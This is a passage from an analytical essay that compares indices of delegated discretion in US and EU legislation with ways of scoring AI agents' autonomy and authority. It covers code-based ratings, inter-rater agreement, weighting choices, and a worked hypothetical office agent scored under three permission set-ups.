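They also found that discretion was higher in the 1960s and lower in the 1980s, with a downward trend overall. The delegation ratio stayed roughly constant on average, while the constraints increased. A single level assigned to each law would not have shown which of the two had changed.

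### The two laws that scored 1.00

Two laws got the maximum score, which requires every provision to delegate authority and the summary to mention no constraints. They were a 1961 appropriation of $500 million for development projects in Latin America and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, which allowed the president to introduce a draft lottery. Both were significant, but the appropriation scored almost twice as high as the act that created NASA, and it is hard to believe that it delegated that much more authority.

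The index estimates the share of a law's own policymaking that Congress left to the executive. A short law that only grants one power, such as the power to spend an appropriation, can therefore get the maximum score. If Congress had put the same appropriation in a bill with nine other provisions that delegated nothing, the delegation ratio would have fallen from 1 to at most 0.1, even though the executive could have spent the same money.

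Short laws are more likely to get extreme scores. A law with one provision has a delegation ratio of either 0 or 1, while each provision in a 100-provision law changes the ratio by only 0.01.

In their theory, Epstein and O'Halloran rank the decisions in a policy area by importance, as a pyramid. Basic decisions, such as who will receive Social Security, are at the top, and details, such as when to mail the checks, are at the bottom. Congress normally makes the top decisions and leaves many of the bottom ones to agencies. But the index counts every provision equally, whatever its level in the pyramid. *Congressional Quarterly*'s editors had already left out minor provisions, which reduces the problem, but major provisions can still differ greatly in importance.

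A share is a sensible measure for Epstein and O'Halloran, who wanted to know whether Congress or the executive fills in the details of a law. It is less suitable for an insurer or regulator who wants to know which of two parties has received more power.

### The European Union version

The political scientist Fabio Franchino adapted the index to European Union law in 2004. His list has 12 types of constraint, ten of which are also in the American list. The other two cover cases where legislators or another executive body may intervene but don't have to. Unlike the American list, his doesn't treat appointment limits, compensations, direct oversight and the legislative veto as separate types.

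Some EU laws give implementing powers to the European Commission, the EU's executive, some to national authorities, and many to both. Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie?*, calculated separate discretion scores for the Commission and national authorities in each of 309 laws adopted between 1985 and 2016. Subtracting one score from the other shows which of the two has more discretion under a law. The Commission's discretion was zero in 107 laws, and national authorities' discretion was zero in 30. National discretion was about twice as high overall.

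Scoring each agent separately avoids averaging one that has wide powers with one that has almost none. Migliorati couldn't give separate scores to the EU's specialised agencies, such as the European Chemicals Agency. The laws often only mention these agencies, while the acts that founded them set out their tasks and constraints, so a coder who used the laws alone would miss most of the limits on them.

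### Variety or frequency of constraints

The index records whether a law contains a type of constraint, but not how often. In 2023, Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, compared this approach with counting every constraint. They define two ratios:

constraint variation ratio = types of constraint present / 12

constraint frequency ratio = total constraints of any type / major provisions.

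An early EU regulation on transport prices required the Commission to consult the Council, which represents the member states' governments, before it could postpone a deadline, and to consult the member states concerned before it could penalise carriers. The variation ratio counts these duties once because both are consultation requirements. Without the second duty, the Commission would have had more freedom to impose penalties, but the variation ratio would have been the same.

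Franchino and colleagues calculated both ratios for two existing collections of major EU laws, one of 158 laws and the other of 276. The ratios correlated at 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities. A law's rank can therefore depend a good deal on which ratio the researcher uses, especially for laws that national authorities carry out. The correlations were weaker in the more recent collection, at 0.57 for the Commission and 0.38 for national authorities.

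The ratios differ most when a law is very long or repeats one type of constraint. Directive 2013/36, a banking law, has 551 provisions. It uses seven of the 12 types of constraint on national authorities, so its variation ratio is 0.58, the highest in the data. But it uses them only 22 times in total, so its frequency ratio is 22/551, or 0.04, which is below average. Two directives on training nurses and midwives contain many detailed rules about subjects such as hours of training, but all of these are rulemaking requirements. Their variation ratio is therefore only 0.08, while their frequency ratio is between 0.36 and 0.38.

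The choice of ratio can greatly change the final index. If Directive 2013/36 delegated authority to national authorities in 30 percent of its provisions, its discretion index would be

with the variation ratio: 0.30 × (1 − 0.58) = 0.13

with the frequency ratio: 0.30 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.29.

Franchino and colleagues prefer the frequency ratio. They argue that repeating a constraint shows that legislators want more control, and that a long law is likely to include many types of constraint even if each applies to very little. In their data, the variation ratio tended to exceed the frequency ratio by more in longer laws. For national authorities, the correlation between this gap and the number of provisions was 0.66.

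If important US laws became longer over the postwar period, they may have come to include more types of constraint for that reason alone. Part of the fall in the US discretion index could then reflect longer laws rather than tighter control of each power.

The frequency ratio is also distorted by a law's length. Suppose a law has 40 provisions and 12 of them delegate a power, each with one constraint. The frequency ratio is 12/40, or 0.30. If legislators add 60 provisions that delegate nothing, it falls to 0.12, although every power has the same constraint as before. Dividing by only the delegating provisions would prevent this drop, but the ratio would be 1 in both cases. The agency's discretion index would then be zero, even if each constraint only required it to consult someone.

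Counting how often constraints appear also undervalues a constraint that covers a whole law. An expiry date may appear only once but end every power in the act. Franchino and colleagues discuss a study by Gastinger and Heldt (2022) that separates such universal constraints from those attached to particular provisions. This method seems better than either ratio because the coder records what each constraint applies to, but it takes more work and requires more decisions.

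The correlations show that the two ratios often disagree, but not which one is right. Franchino and colleagues support the frequency ratio with arguments about what legislators probably intended, but they have no independent measure of that intention to check the ratio against. Their case is strong for short laws with repeated constraints but weaker for long laws with a few general limits.

### How continuous the index is

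The EU's variation ratio can take only 13 values because a law can have from 0 to 12 types. No law in Franchino and colleagues' data used more than seven types, so only eight values occurred, fewer than the ten levels on the Sheridan–Verplank scale.

The discretion index is finer-grained because it also depends on the delegation ratio. A law with 40 provisions can have 41 delegation ratios, and the formula combines each with the constraints. But for a law with only one provision, the American index has 15 possible values, starting with 1, 0.93 and 0.86.

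The frequency ratio usually has more possible values than the variation ratio, because its denominator is the number of provisions, which was more than 12 in 92 percent of the EU laws. For the same reason, the frequency ratio is usually less sensitive to a coder's mistakes. Wrongly recording a new type of constraint raises the variation ratio by 0.08 in any law. Wrongly recording one extra constraint raises the frequency ratio by 0.01 in a law with 100 provisions, but by 0.20 in a law with five.

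Mistakes are likely when the categories are similar. Anastasopoulos and Bertelli used Franchino's hand-coded provisions to train 16 classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to find constraints in EU laws. Franchino and colleagues judge that only five of the classifiers perform well. Some of the others have difficulty with provisions that differ by a few important words, such as whether another executive body *may* or *must* intervene.

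A coder could merge these two types to avoid the confusion. The frequency ratio would stay the same, but the variation ratio would change because the list would have 11 types instead of 12. The score therefore depends partly on how finely the researcher divides constraints into types, just as the delegation ratio depends on how finely someone divides the provisions.

Franchino and colleagues also built their own program, which uses grammar to identify who has to do what. Its constraint counts correlated with hand coding at 0.64 for national authorities and 0.47 for the Commission, compared with 0.47 and 0.30 for the older classifiers. The program is better than those classifiers, but not nearly good enough to replace a careful human coder for a single law.

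### Equal weights

The index gives every type of constraint the same weight, although some restrict an agency far more than others. Suppose two laws delegate authority in every provision. One requires the agency to publish a report, which leaves it almost free to act. The other requires congressional approval before any of the agency's decisions take effect, so the agency can only make proposals. Both laws score 13/14, or 0.93, because each has one type of constraint.

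In *Delegating Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran report a factor analysis of the constraints, a method that looks for patterns in which constraints occur together and estimates how strongly each one is associated with an underlying factor. This can help show whether the constraints belong in one index. A researcher could also use the estimates, called loadings, as weights, but a loading depends on how a constraint occurs alongside others, not on how much it restricts an agency. If Congress usually adds reporting and consultation requirements to the same laws, both could have high loadings even if agencies easily comply with them.

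Franchino and colleagues accept that constraints differ in strength but consider weighting them difficult in practice. Someone would have to decide, for example, how many consultation requirements equal one legislative veto, and the answer probably depends on the agency and the subject. Franchino and colleagues also find that incorrect weights don't appear to harm one of their two ratios more than the other.

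Equal weights are easier to defend in a study of many laws than in a comparison of two. If the resulting errors are unrelated to which party holds the presidency, they should partly cancel out when a researcher compares averages under unified and divided government, but not when someone compares one law that requires congressional approval with another that requires a report.

### What the summaries leave out

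Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, credit Epstein and O'Halloran with the first measure to include both delegation and constraint, but object to several parts of it. Like Franchino and colleagues, they point out that it counts each type of constraint only once, so a law with a hundred time limits counts as less constrained than a law with one time limit and one reporting requirement.

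They also doubt that summaries are reliable enough. To check, they read the full text of two laws with extreme scores. The first was the 1961 appropriation for Latin America, which had scored 1.00. Its text prohibited lending the money at interest rates above the legal rate in the borrowing country, or at rates the Inter-American Development Bank considered excessive. In its report on the bill, a Senate committee also asked for updates on the loans twice a year. Committee reports aren't law, but agencies usually comply to stay on good terms with the committees that fund them.

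The second was the Revenue and Expenditure Control Act of 1968, which had scored zero. It capped the number of civilian federal employees but let the director of the Bureau of the Budget move vacancies between agencies, including when the director thought this would make the government more efficient. It also let the Treasury secretary exempt corporations from some tax requirements. These are clearly discretionary powers, so the score should have been above zero.

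Missing a delegation can matter more than missing a constraint. Adding the reporting requirement to the 1961 law would lower its score only from 1.00 to 0.93, and the interest-rate limit wouldn't count at all, because it is not one of the 14 types of constraint. But if a summary listed only four provisions and the coder missed one that delegated power, the delegation ratio would be too low by 0.25.

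Bolton and Thrower chose these laws because extreme scores make the problem clearest. The examples show that summaries can omit important powers and limits, but not how often they do. A better test would be to choose laws at random and score each one from both its summary and its full text. Still, the summaries gave Epstein and O'Halloran a fairly uniform list of major provisions for hundreds of laws, which would have taken much longer to produce from the full texts.

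Another objection is that the index covers only important new laws. It also can't show Congress taking discretion away. The lowest possible score is zero, so a law that only repealed an agency's powers would score the same as one that had nothing to do with the agency. Researchers can't easily follow one agency from year to year either, because many laws delegate to several agencies at once. Separate scores for each recipient, like those for the Commission and national authorities, would help with this last problem. The others matter less to someone who only wants to score a single grant of power, such as an AI agent's mandate.

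Huber and Shipan (2002) treated a longer statute as a sign of tighter control, but Bolton and Thrower object that longer statutes may also delegate more.

Bolton and Thrower's measure divides the budget Congress gives an agency by the number of pages about that agency in the appropriations committee's report. They treat a larger budget as more delegation and more pages of instructions as more constraint. Across the federal agencies they measured from 1980 to 2013, the average was about $134 million per page. Congress sets budgets every year, so the measure can fall as well as rise.

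When the party opposing the president controlled the chamber that wrote the report, discretion by this measure was about 16 to 24 percent lower. This agrees with Epstein and O'Halloran's result for divided government, although the two studies used different documents and mostly different years. The agreement is good evidence that both measures detect real changes in discretion on average, but weaker evidence about any particular agency or law. A small regulator can have great power over an industry, and a large agency may spend most of its budget on payments it must make.

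## Scoring AI agents from their code, attribute by attribute

Epstein and O'Halloran scored laws by answering the same short questions about each law's summary. An assessor can score an AI agent's code in a similar way. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried this on ten open-source applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for making language-model agents. Three researchers read the code and rated each application low, middle or high on five attributes.

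The method has features of both a level framework and an index. It rates an application on five attributes, each with its own three-step scale, instead of assigning it one level, but it has no formula for combining the ratings.

Reading an agent's code is cheaper than testing the agent while it runs, and the agent can't do any damage during the assessment. An assessor can also read the code before anyone deploys the agent.

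### The five attributes and their code flags

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container | Internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible but finite | No set end |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about stopping | Never consults the user |
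| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A container is a sealed-off software environment that keeps an agent from directly changing the computer it runs on.

The first two attributes concern an agent's possible impact and the other three concern oversight, so "autonomy" is broader here than in the framework of Feng and colleagues, who treat an agent's tools separately. A combined score would be closer to a measure of authority than of autonomy alone.

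The raters looked for particular settings, or flags, in the code. The simplest is "human_input_mode", which every AutoGen agent has. The rating is low if this flag is set to "always", middle if it is set to "terminate" or differs between the agents in one application, and high if it is set to "never".

For orchestration, the raters looked for a maximum number of rounds or automatic replies. A maximum of one gives a low rating, a larger maximum gives a middle rating, and no maximum gives a high rating. For actions, the rating is high unless the developer has explicitly switched off code execution. If code execution is off, the agent can still get a middle rating when its instructions tell it to execute functions. An agent can therefore get the highest rating on either attribute because its developer left out a line.

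Eight of the ten applications could run any code, and seven never consulted the user. Seven also got the highest rating for environment, although AutoGen runs code in a container by default. One of those seven was Composio, a platform for building agents, whose developers consistently overrode that default.

### How well the raters agreed

Cihon and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works for three or more raters:

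κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*).

*A* is the share of rating pairs that match. *C* is the share that would match if the raters had assigned ratings at random, using each category as often as they actually did.

The overall κ was 0.64. It was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions. By a common convention, agreement is "substantial" above about 0.6, so environment, observability and actions fell short. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that this convention comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for evaluating AI. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement figure corrected for chance.

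Fleiss' κ also ignores the order of the ratings, so a disagreement between low and high counts the same as one between low and middle. The κ of 0.94 in the developer survey by Choudhuri and colleagues took into account how far apart the ratings were, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

The low κ for actions is a problem for anyone building an index, because a count of powers has to start with what the agent can do. The raters had difficulty because AutoGen's settings are only one source of an agent's powers. A developer can also write custom tools or add a second framework, which raters have to find elsewhere in the code.

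The low κ for actions may partly reflect how unevenly the ratings were spread. In the final ratings, eight applications were high on actions and two were in the middle. If the raters' separate ratings had the same spread, chance alone would make 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of pairs match, and a κ of 0.30 would mean that about 78 percent actually matched. The same calculation gives about 80 percent for orchestration, where the ratings were more evenly spread. The raters may therefore have disagreed about actions only slightly more often than about orchestration.

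This is only partly reassuring. Most of the applications could run any code, so agreement about them doesn't show that raters can reliably distinguish less obvious cases. Also, with only three raters and ten applications, changing one rating could move κ for actions by about 0.2.

Later work suggests that powers are easier to code one at a time. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, had a language model classify 177,436 tools that developers had published for agents as perception (reading data), reasoning (analysing it) or action (changing something outside the agent). When people classified samples themselves, they agreed with the model on 81 percent of individual tools (κ = 0.7), compared with 78 percent of whole servers, which are packages of several tools (κ = 0.5).

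Agreement was worse for environments. People agreed with the model 72 percent of the time about whether a server gave access to a narrow environment or a general one, such as the whole web, and κ was only 0.3. In the pilot, raters had agreed better about environments than about actions. The two studies used different categories, so this isn't a failed replication, but it does suggest that agreement depends heavily on the unit being coded. Judging one described tool is a much smaller task than judging everything an application might do, which favours listing an agent's powers separately, as Epstein and O'Halloran did with provisions.

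Stein also found that action tools rose from 27 percent of tool downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. This indicates that developers are giving agents more power to change things, but not necessarily more autonomy, which Stein says depends on how an agent is configured rather than on its tools.

### Turning five ratings into a total

Cihon and colleagues published no total score. We calculated the totals below from their ratings, counting low as 0, middle as 1 and high as 2.

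| Application | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen Studio | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Sibyl System | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Letta | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Langflow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-Academic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Composio | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Dream Team | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
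| h2oGPT | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| AutoTx | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| GraphRag_Ollama | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

GPT-Academic scores 7 and Composio 6. On human involvement alone, Composio is more autonomous, because it never consults its user while GPT-Academic always does. GPT-Academic's overall score is higher because its agents can interact without a set end and it gives users less information about what the agents are doing.

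The two applications have the same ratings for actions and environment, so only the other three attributes affect their order. If *o*, *h* and *v* are the weights for orchestration, human in the loop and observability, GPT-Academic's lead is

2*o* + *v* − 2*h*.

With equal weights of 1, the lead is 1 point. If human involvement counts more than one and a half times as much as each of the other attributes, Composio ranks higher. Someone worried about agents acting without permission could easily justify giving human involvement a weight of 2. Equal weights are a choice, as they are for the types of constraint in a statute, and here that choice determines which agent ranks higher.

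The scores also depend on the number given to the middle rating. AutoTx and Composio tie at 6, but AutoTx has four middle ratings and Composio has none. AutoTx would fall to 4 if the middle rating counted as 0.5 and rise to 8 if it counted as 1.5, while Composio would stay at 6. Because the ratings are ordinal, the code doesn't determine which value is right.

An assessor can compare 20 of the 45 possible pairs of applications without weights, because one application's ratings are at least as high as the other's on all five attributes. AutoGen Studio, for example, matches or exceeds Composio on each. Two of the 20 pairs have identical ratings. The other 25 comparisons depend on the weights, but only 11 do if the assessor leaves out observability. One reason to leave it out is that a log records what an agent did but doesn't reduce its powers or require it to ask permission.

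Adding the ratings also ignores how the attributes interact. Cihon and colleagues describe impact as a product of what an agent can do and where it does it. An agent that can only converse can do little more in an unconstrained environment, but it would still get two points for it. The discretion index avoids this problem because a law that delegates nothing scores zero whatever its constraints.

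Other attribute-based scores have the same problem with weights. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates six AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once for behaviour during a user's task and once for behaviour when idle. Siri averaged higher than ChatGPT during tasks (1.71 against 1.57) but lower when idle (0.29 against 0.86). Presgraves keeps the two averages separate. If they were combined, Siri would rank above ChatGPT only if behaviour during tasks made up more than about 80 percent of the score. The ratings are weak evidence, since one person made them all and had developed the system that scored highest.

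*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) rates platforms from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions and adds the scores with equal weights. It describes equal weighting as defensible for a general overview, but recommends that a company choosing a platform set its own weights to suit its work. Nobody kept the raters' separate scores, so how closely they agreed is unknown.

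An assessor can avoid weights by using only the highest rating. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores twelve attributes from 1 to 3. An agent with any 3 is in the top risk tier, one with a 2 but no 3 is medium-risk, and one with only 1s is low-risk. The framework also averages the scores, but under its published rules the average never changes the tier. Using the highest rating ensures that low scores can't hide a dangerous power, but it distinguishes very little between agents. Applied to the pilot's ratings, the same rule would put every application except GraphRag_Ollama in the top tier.

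### What the code doesn't show

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how users and agents interact. They would rather use their assisted evaluation, which measures how much help an agent needs while it works. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of code inspection. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They say it might depend on which actions need approval, which their three ratings don't record.

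Even the "always" setting can be misleading, because it gives the same low rating to agents that may behave differently when nobody responds. An AutoGen agent with this setting asks for human input after every step. If its developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may continue after a delay; otherwise it waits. This is roughly the difference between level 6 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale, where the action goes ahead if the human doesn't respond, and level 5, where it needs the human's approval.

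Applications made up of several agents are even harder to score. Dream Team and GraphRag_Ollama each have one agent that involves a human and others that work without one. The rule for mixed settings seems to put both in the middle, but the raters agreed on high for Dream Team and low for GraphRag_Ollama. They may have had good reasons, such as how much work each agent does, but someone applying the flag mechanically would get different results.

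A limit in the code may also fail to limit the agent. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches agents' code for loops that could continue indefinitely. They argue that a maximum somewhere in the code isn't enough, because it may not cover the part that repeats. In one project, the code kept calling a language model as long as the model's output included another web search request. The code contained a command to exit a loop, but it exited only an inner loop, not the one making these calls.

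The program examined 6,549 repositories and reported 74 possible failures. The researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, or less than 1 percent of the repositories. The pilot's simpler flag had classed three of ten applications as unbounded. The samples differ, and the program may have missed some loops, but a missing maximum is probably a poor predictor that an agent will run forever, because a time limit or some other condition may stop it.

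*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects. In 148 of them, agents could run commands on a computer. Of these, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 103 had sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a restricted environment.

Agents look much more closely supervised in these figures than in the pilot, but Dai and colleagues recorded only whether a control was present, not whether it was switched on or worked. All ten AutoGen applications could therefore count as having a way to consult the user, because the framework provides one, but seven had it set to "never". In 152 of the 157 projects, agents could also get similar powers by more than one route, so an approval rule for one route might not apply to another.

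The person who runs an agent can change its authority without changing its code. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can run commands under different approval and sandbox settings. Some of the pilot's applications, including Composio and AutoGen Studio, are platforms on which users build agents with varying degrees of autonomy. A single rating for such a platform applies only to the configuration the raters examined.

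Outsiders often can't inspect the code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 23 of them fully closed-source. Despite its name, it is a catalogue with no overall score. It has 45 entries for each agent, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350. But reviewing an existing entry is easier than coding it from scratch, so this discrepancy rate isn't comparable to the pilot's κ. The team found no information for another 227 entries.

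Staufer and colleagues often rate an agent's autonomy as a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from level 2 to 4 on the user-role scale, and browser agents range from level 4 to 5. HubSpot's Breeze agents require approval for actions by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically and work in the background without approval, which is level 5. An assessor would need to see a particular customer's settings to know which arrangement it uses.

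## One AI agent scored by levels and by the discretion index

An owner's settings can change an agent's authority without changing the agent itself, so one way to compare autonomy levels with a discretion index is to score a single agent under different settings. In this hypothetical example, an office agent has a list of 20 types of action, and its owner can choose from three set-ups.

| Types of action | A | B | C |
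|---|---|---|---|
| File scanned documents, book meeting rooms, send meeting reminders, write minutes | Allowed, with a log | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Read mail, search files, draft replies, compare quotes, pass on queries, edit shared documents | Forbidden | Allowed | Needs approval |
| Delete old files, e-mail outsiders | Forbidden | Weekly report | Needs approval |
| Move meetings | Forbidden | Must consult attendees | Needs approval |
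| Update customer records | Forbidden | Must follow a set procedure | Needs approval |
| Order supplies | Forbidden | Spending cap | Needs approval |
| Book travel | Forbidden | Spending cap, and the power expires after three months | Needs approval |
| Pay invoices, issue refunds | Forbidden | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Sign contracts, change access rights | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

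In set-up A, the agent does four minor jobs unsupervised and keeps a log. In B, it may take 18 of the 20 types of action, subject to six types of limit that are applied nine times in total. One of the six is the user's approval, which the agent needs to make payments. In C, the agent may take the same 18 types of action, but the user decides what to do next and must approve every action.

All three set-ups also have an emergency off switch. The scores below leave it out, just as Epstein and O'Halloran don't count Congress's power to repeal a law as a constraint.

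### Opposite rankings

A is level 5 on the user-role scale of Feng and colleagues, because the user can only read the log or switch the agent off. B is level 4, because the user approves consequential actions, which here are payments and refunds. C is level 1, where an agent may propose actions but carries them out only after the user approves.

Level 1 fits C better than level 4 because C's user decides what to do next as well as approving every action. C could arguably be at level 4, though, since users at that level can choose which actions need approval, and C's user could have chosen all of them. Moving C to level 4 would tie it with B, but A would still rank highest.

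For the discretion index, the delegation ratio *r* is the share of the 20 types that the agent may perform. This assumes that every permitted action leaves the agent some choice, such as which room to book. Among the 14 types of constraint in statutes, A's log is closest to a reporting requirement. C's approval rule is closest to required legislative action, since the user, like Congress, is the principal. The statutory formula, *r* × (1 − types of limit / 14), then gives these scores:

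| Set-up | Level | Actions allowed | Types of limit | Discretion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 × 13/14 = 0.186 |
| B | 4 | 18 | 6 | 0.90 × 8/14 = 0.514 |
| C | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0.90 × 13/14 = 0.836 |

The index exactly reverses the order of the levels. The ratings by Cihon and colleagues contained a smaller reversal, since GPT-Academic had a higher total than Composio but a lower rating for human involvement.

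A scores about the same as the average important US law, and B about the same as the act that created NASA. Only three of the 257 laws scored higher than C, although C's agent needs permission to send a meeting reminder.

The two measures rank A and B in opposite orders because levels don't depend on how many powers the owner has granted. If the owner of set-up A allowed all 20 actions and kept only the log, the agent would still be at level 5, but its index would rise from 0.186 to 0.929.

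This matters when another framework uses the level as an input. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* maps level 5 to high risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium risk, and levels 1 and 2 to low risk. Before considering other factors, ARC therefore rates the agent that books meeting rooms as high-risk and the one that can e-mail customers and delete files as medium-risk.

B and C change places for a different reason. The index counts approval of every action as one limit, so the approval rule lowers C's score only from 0.9 to 0.836. A rule requiring approval only for meeting reminders would lower it by the same amount. B's six types of limit lower its score from 0.9 to 0.514, although ten of its actions have no limit.

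The disagreement about A and B comes from a real difference in what people mean by authority. A's agent has complete freedom in a small area, while B's has a little less freedom in a much larger one. The index is wrong about B and C, at least if authority means what an agent can do on its own. Without anyone's approval, B's agent can take 16 types of action, A's can take four, and C's can take none. C's agent still has some influence because it chooses the details of what it proposes, but it has less room for choice than B's on nearly everything.

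Some autonomy scales would rank the set-ups differently from the user-role scale. If an assessor using Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale counts all 20 types of action, set-up B belongs at A.3 because it does most of them independently, set-up A belongs at A.2 because it does a range of them, and set-up C comes last. But an assessor who counted only the four jobs given to set-up A's agent could put it at A.4, because it does all four by itself.

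The index also depends on what the coder counts. A scores low only because all three set-ups are scored against the same list of 20 actions. If a coder scored each set-up against its own list of permitted actions, every delegation ratio would be 1, and the scores would be 0.93 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.93 for C. Anyone who applies the index to agents from different companies therefore needs a common list of actions.

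### Counting every limit

An obvious correction is to count how often each limit applies. The variant below is our own, based on the frequency ratio that Franchino and colleagues prefer for EU laws:

score = *r* × (1 − limits attached / 20).

A's log covers each of its four allowed actions, so it counts four times. B has nine limits and C has 18 approvals. The scores are

A: 0.20 × (1 − 4/20) = 0.16

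B: 0.90 × (1 − 9/20) = 0.495

C: 0.90 × (1 − 18/20) = 0.09.

This ranks B first, A second and C last. Counting the actions each agent can take without approval gives the same order, but the agreement depends on some details of the example.

The coder has to decide how to count a rule that applies to everything. Gastinger and Heldt treat such rules separately in EU laws. For example, a regulation on development aid expired as a whole in 2020, and a coder needs to record that only once. The regulation also let legislators revoke the Commission's powers in four separate areas, and for that rule the number of areas matters.

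C's owner could write the approval rule as one sentence covering every action. If the coder counted it once, C would score 0.90 × (1 − 1/20) = 0.855 and rank first again, while A would score 0.19. Counting a universal rule once may be reasonable for an expiry date, but here the score would depend on whether the owner wrote one sentence or 18, so the coder has to count the actions that a rule covers.

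Counting each log as a limit distorts the discretion index. If an agent's only limit is a log on every allowed action, it has as many limits as allowed actions, so its score is *r* × (1 − *r*). That score rises until the agent may do ten of the 20 actions, then falls, reaching zero for an agent that may do all 20 unsupervised.

B's score would also fall if it kept a log like A's. With 18 more limits, its score would be 0.90 × (1 − 27/20) = −0.315. A coder could replace negative scores with zero, but B would still rank below C because its owner had added record-keeping.

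Dividing by the number of allowed actions instead of 20 makes the problem more obvious. A has four limits on four actions, so it scores 0.20 × (1 − 4/4) = 0. C also scores 0, and B scores 0.90 × (1 − 9/18) = 0.45. A's agent works entirely by itself and C's can't do anything by itself, but they tie because the index counts a log as much as an approval.

### Splitting an action

A coder can also change the index by dividing the list differently. Suppose the coder splits "book meeting rooms" into booking small rooms, booking large rooms and booking rooms in other buildings. A now has six allowed actions out of 22, so *r* rises from 0.20 to 0.27 and the statutory index from 0.186 to 0.253. The index has risen 36 percent, although the agent can do only what it could before. For B and C, the index rises by only about 1 percent, because most of their actions already counted as allowed.

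Splitting an action that A's agent may not perform lowers A's index. If the coder lists domestic, foreign and recurring invoices separately, the index falls to 0.169.

The order of the set-ups is more stable than their scores. A would overtake B on the statutory index only if the coder split each of A's four jobs into six, which would give A 0.557 and B 0.543. A can never overtake C this way, because C allows everything A allows and has the same number of types of limit. The index is therefore fairly safe for ranking set-ups that differ as much as these do, but less safe for deciding whether an agent is above a cut-off such as 0.2.

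Splitting an action into parts sometimes really changes an agent's authority. Safin and Balta describe a design tactic called write staging, in which an agent creates a provisional record and a separate step makes it official. A company that divides "pay invoices" into preparing a payment and releasing it can let the agent do the first and keep the second for itself. *Toward a Science of Intent* proves that stricter conditions can only shrink the set of actions an agent may take by itself, but the proof doesn't cover revisions that split one broad action into safer parts. A coder who finds a longer list in a new mandate has to check whether the owner changed the agent's powers or only described them in more detail.

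### High stakes and vague instructions

Neither instrument measures how much is at stake. Suppose the owner of set-up A replaces the agent's four jobs with paying invoices, issuing refunds, signing contracts and changing access rights, and still requires only a log. The agent could now empty the company's bank account, but it stays at level 5, with the same statutory index of 0.186 and frequency score of 0.16.

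Stakes matter slightly at level 4, where the user approves consequential actions, but the level number doesn't show which actions those are.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) compare a fully autonomous read-only agent with an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Looking only at the actions involved, they consider the read-only agent less risky, although autonomy levels would rank it higher. They add that access to sensitive data can make it much riskier. Risk and authority are different, so a measure of authority doesn't have to predict losses. Still, most people would say that an employee who can sign contracts has more authority than one who can book rooms.

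Counting actions one at a time also misses what an agent can do by combining them. B's agent may read mail and may write to outsiders, so it can forward a confidential message. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of an institution that lets someone draft a payment instruction or approve a payment, but not do both in the same workflow. Listing these as two separate permissions would overstate what the person may do.

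The level and the index also leave out how vague the user's instructions are. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that the request "Handle my travel" leaves open the spending limit, which airports are acceptable, whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket and who may see the traveller's identity documents. Another user might name the flight, the fare and the passenger. With set-up B, both users have a level 4 agent with an index of 0.514, although the second has left the agent almost nothing to decide.

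An instruction can be unclear about which type of action the user wants. *Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example "Notify the customer", which could mean drafting a message, sending it, logging it or asking for approval. In set-up B, three of the agent's powers might be relevant, and only the power to write to outsiders carries a reporting duty.

The statutory index deals with vagueness a little better when applied to laws, because the coder reads each provision to decide whether its wording leaves the executive a choice. An agent's settings don't include the requests that users will type later, but a coder could calculate a separate ratio for each request. "Handle my travel" leaves all four of Zhu and Cai's questions open, for a ratio of 1, while a request that specifies the airport and a maximum fare leaves two open, for a ratio of 0.5. However, each ratio measures the authority in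 only one request, and an office agent might receive hundreds a week.

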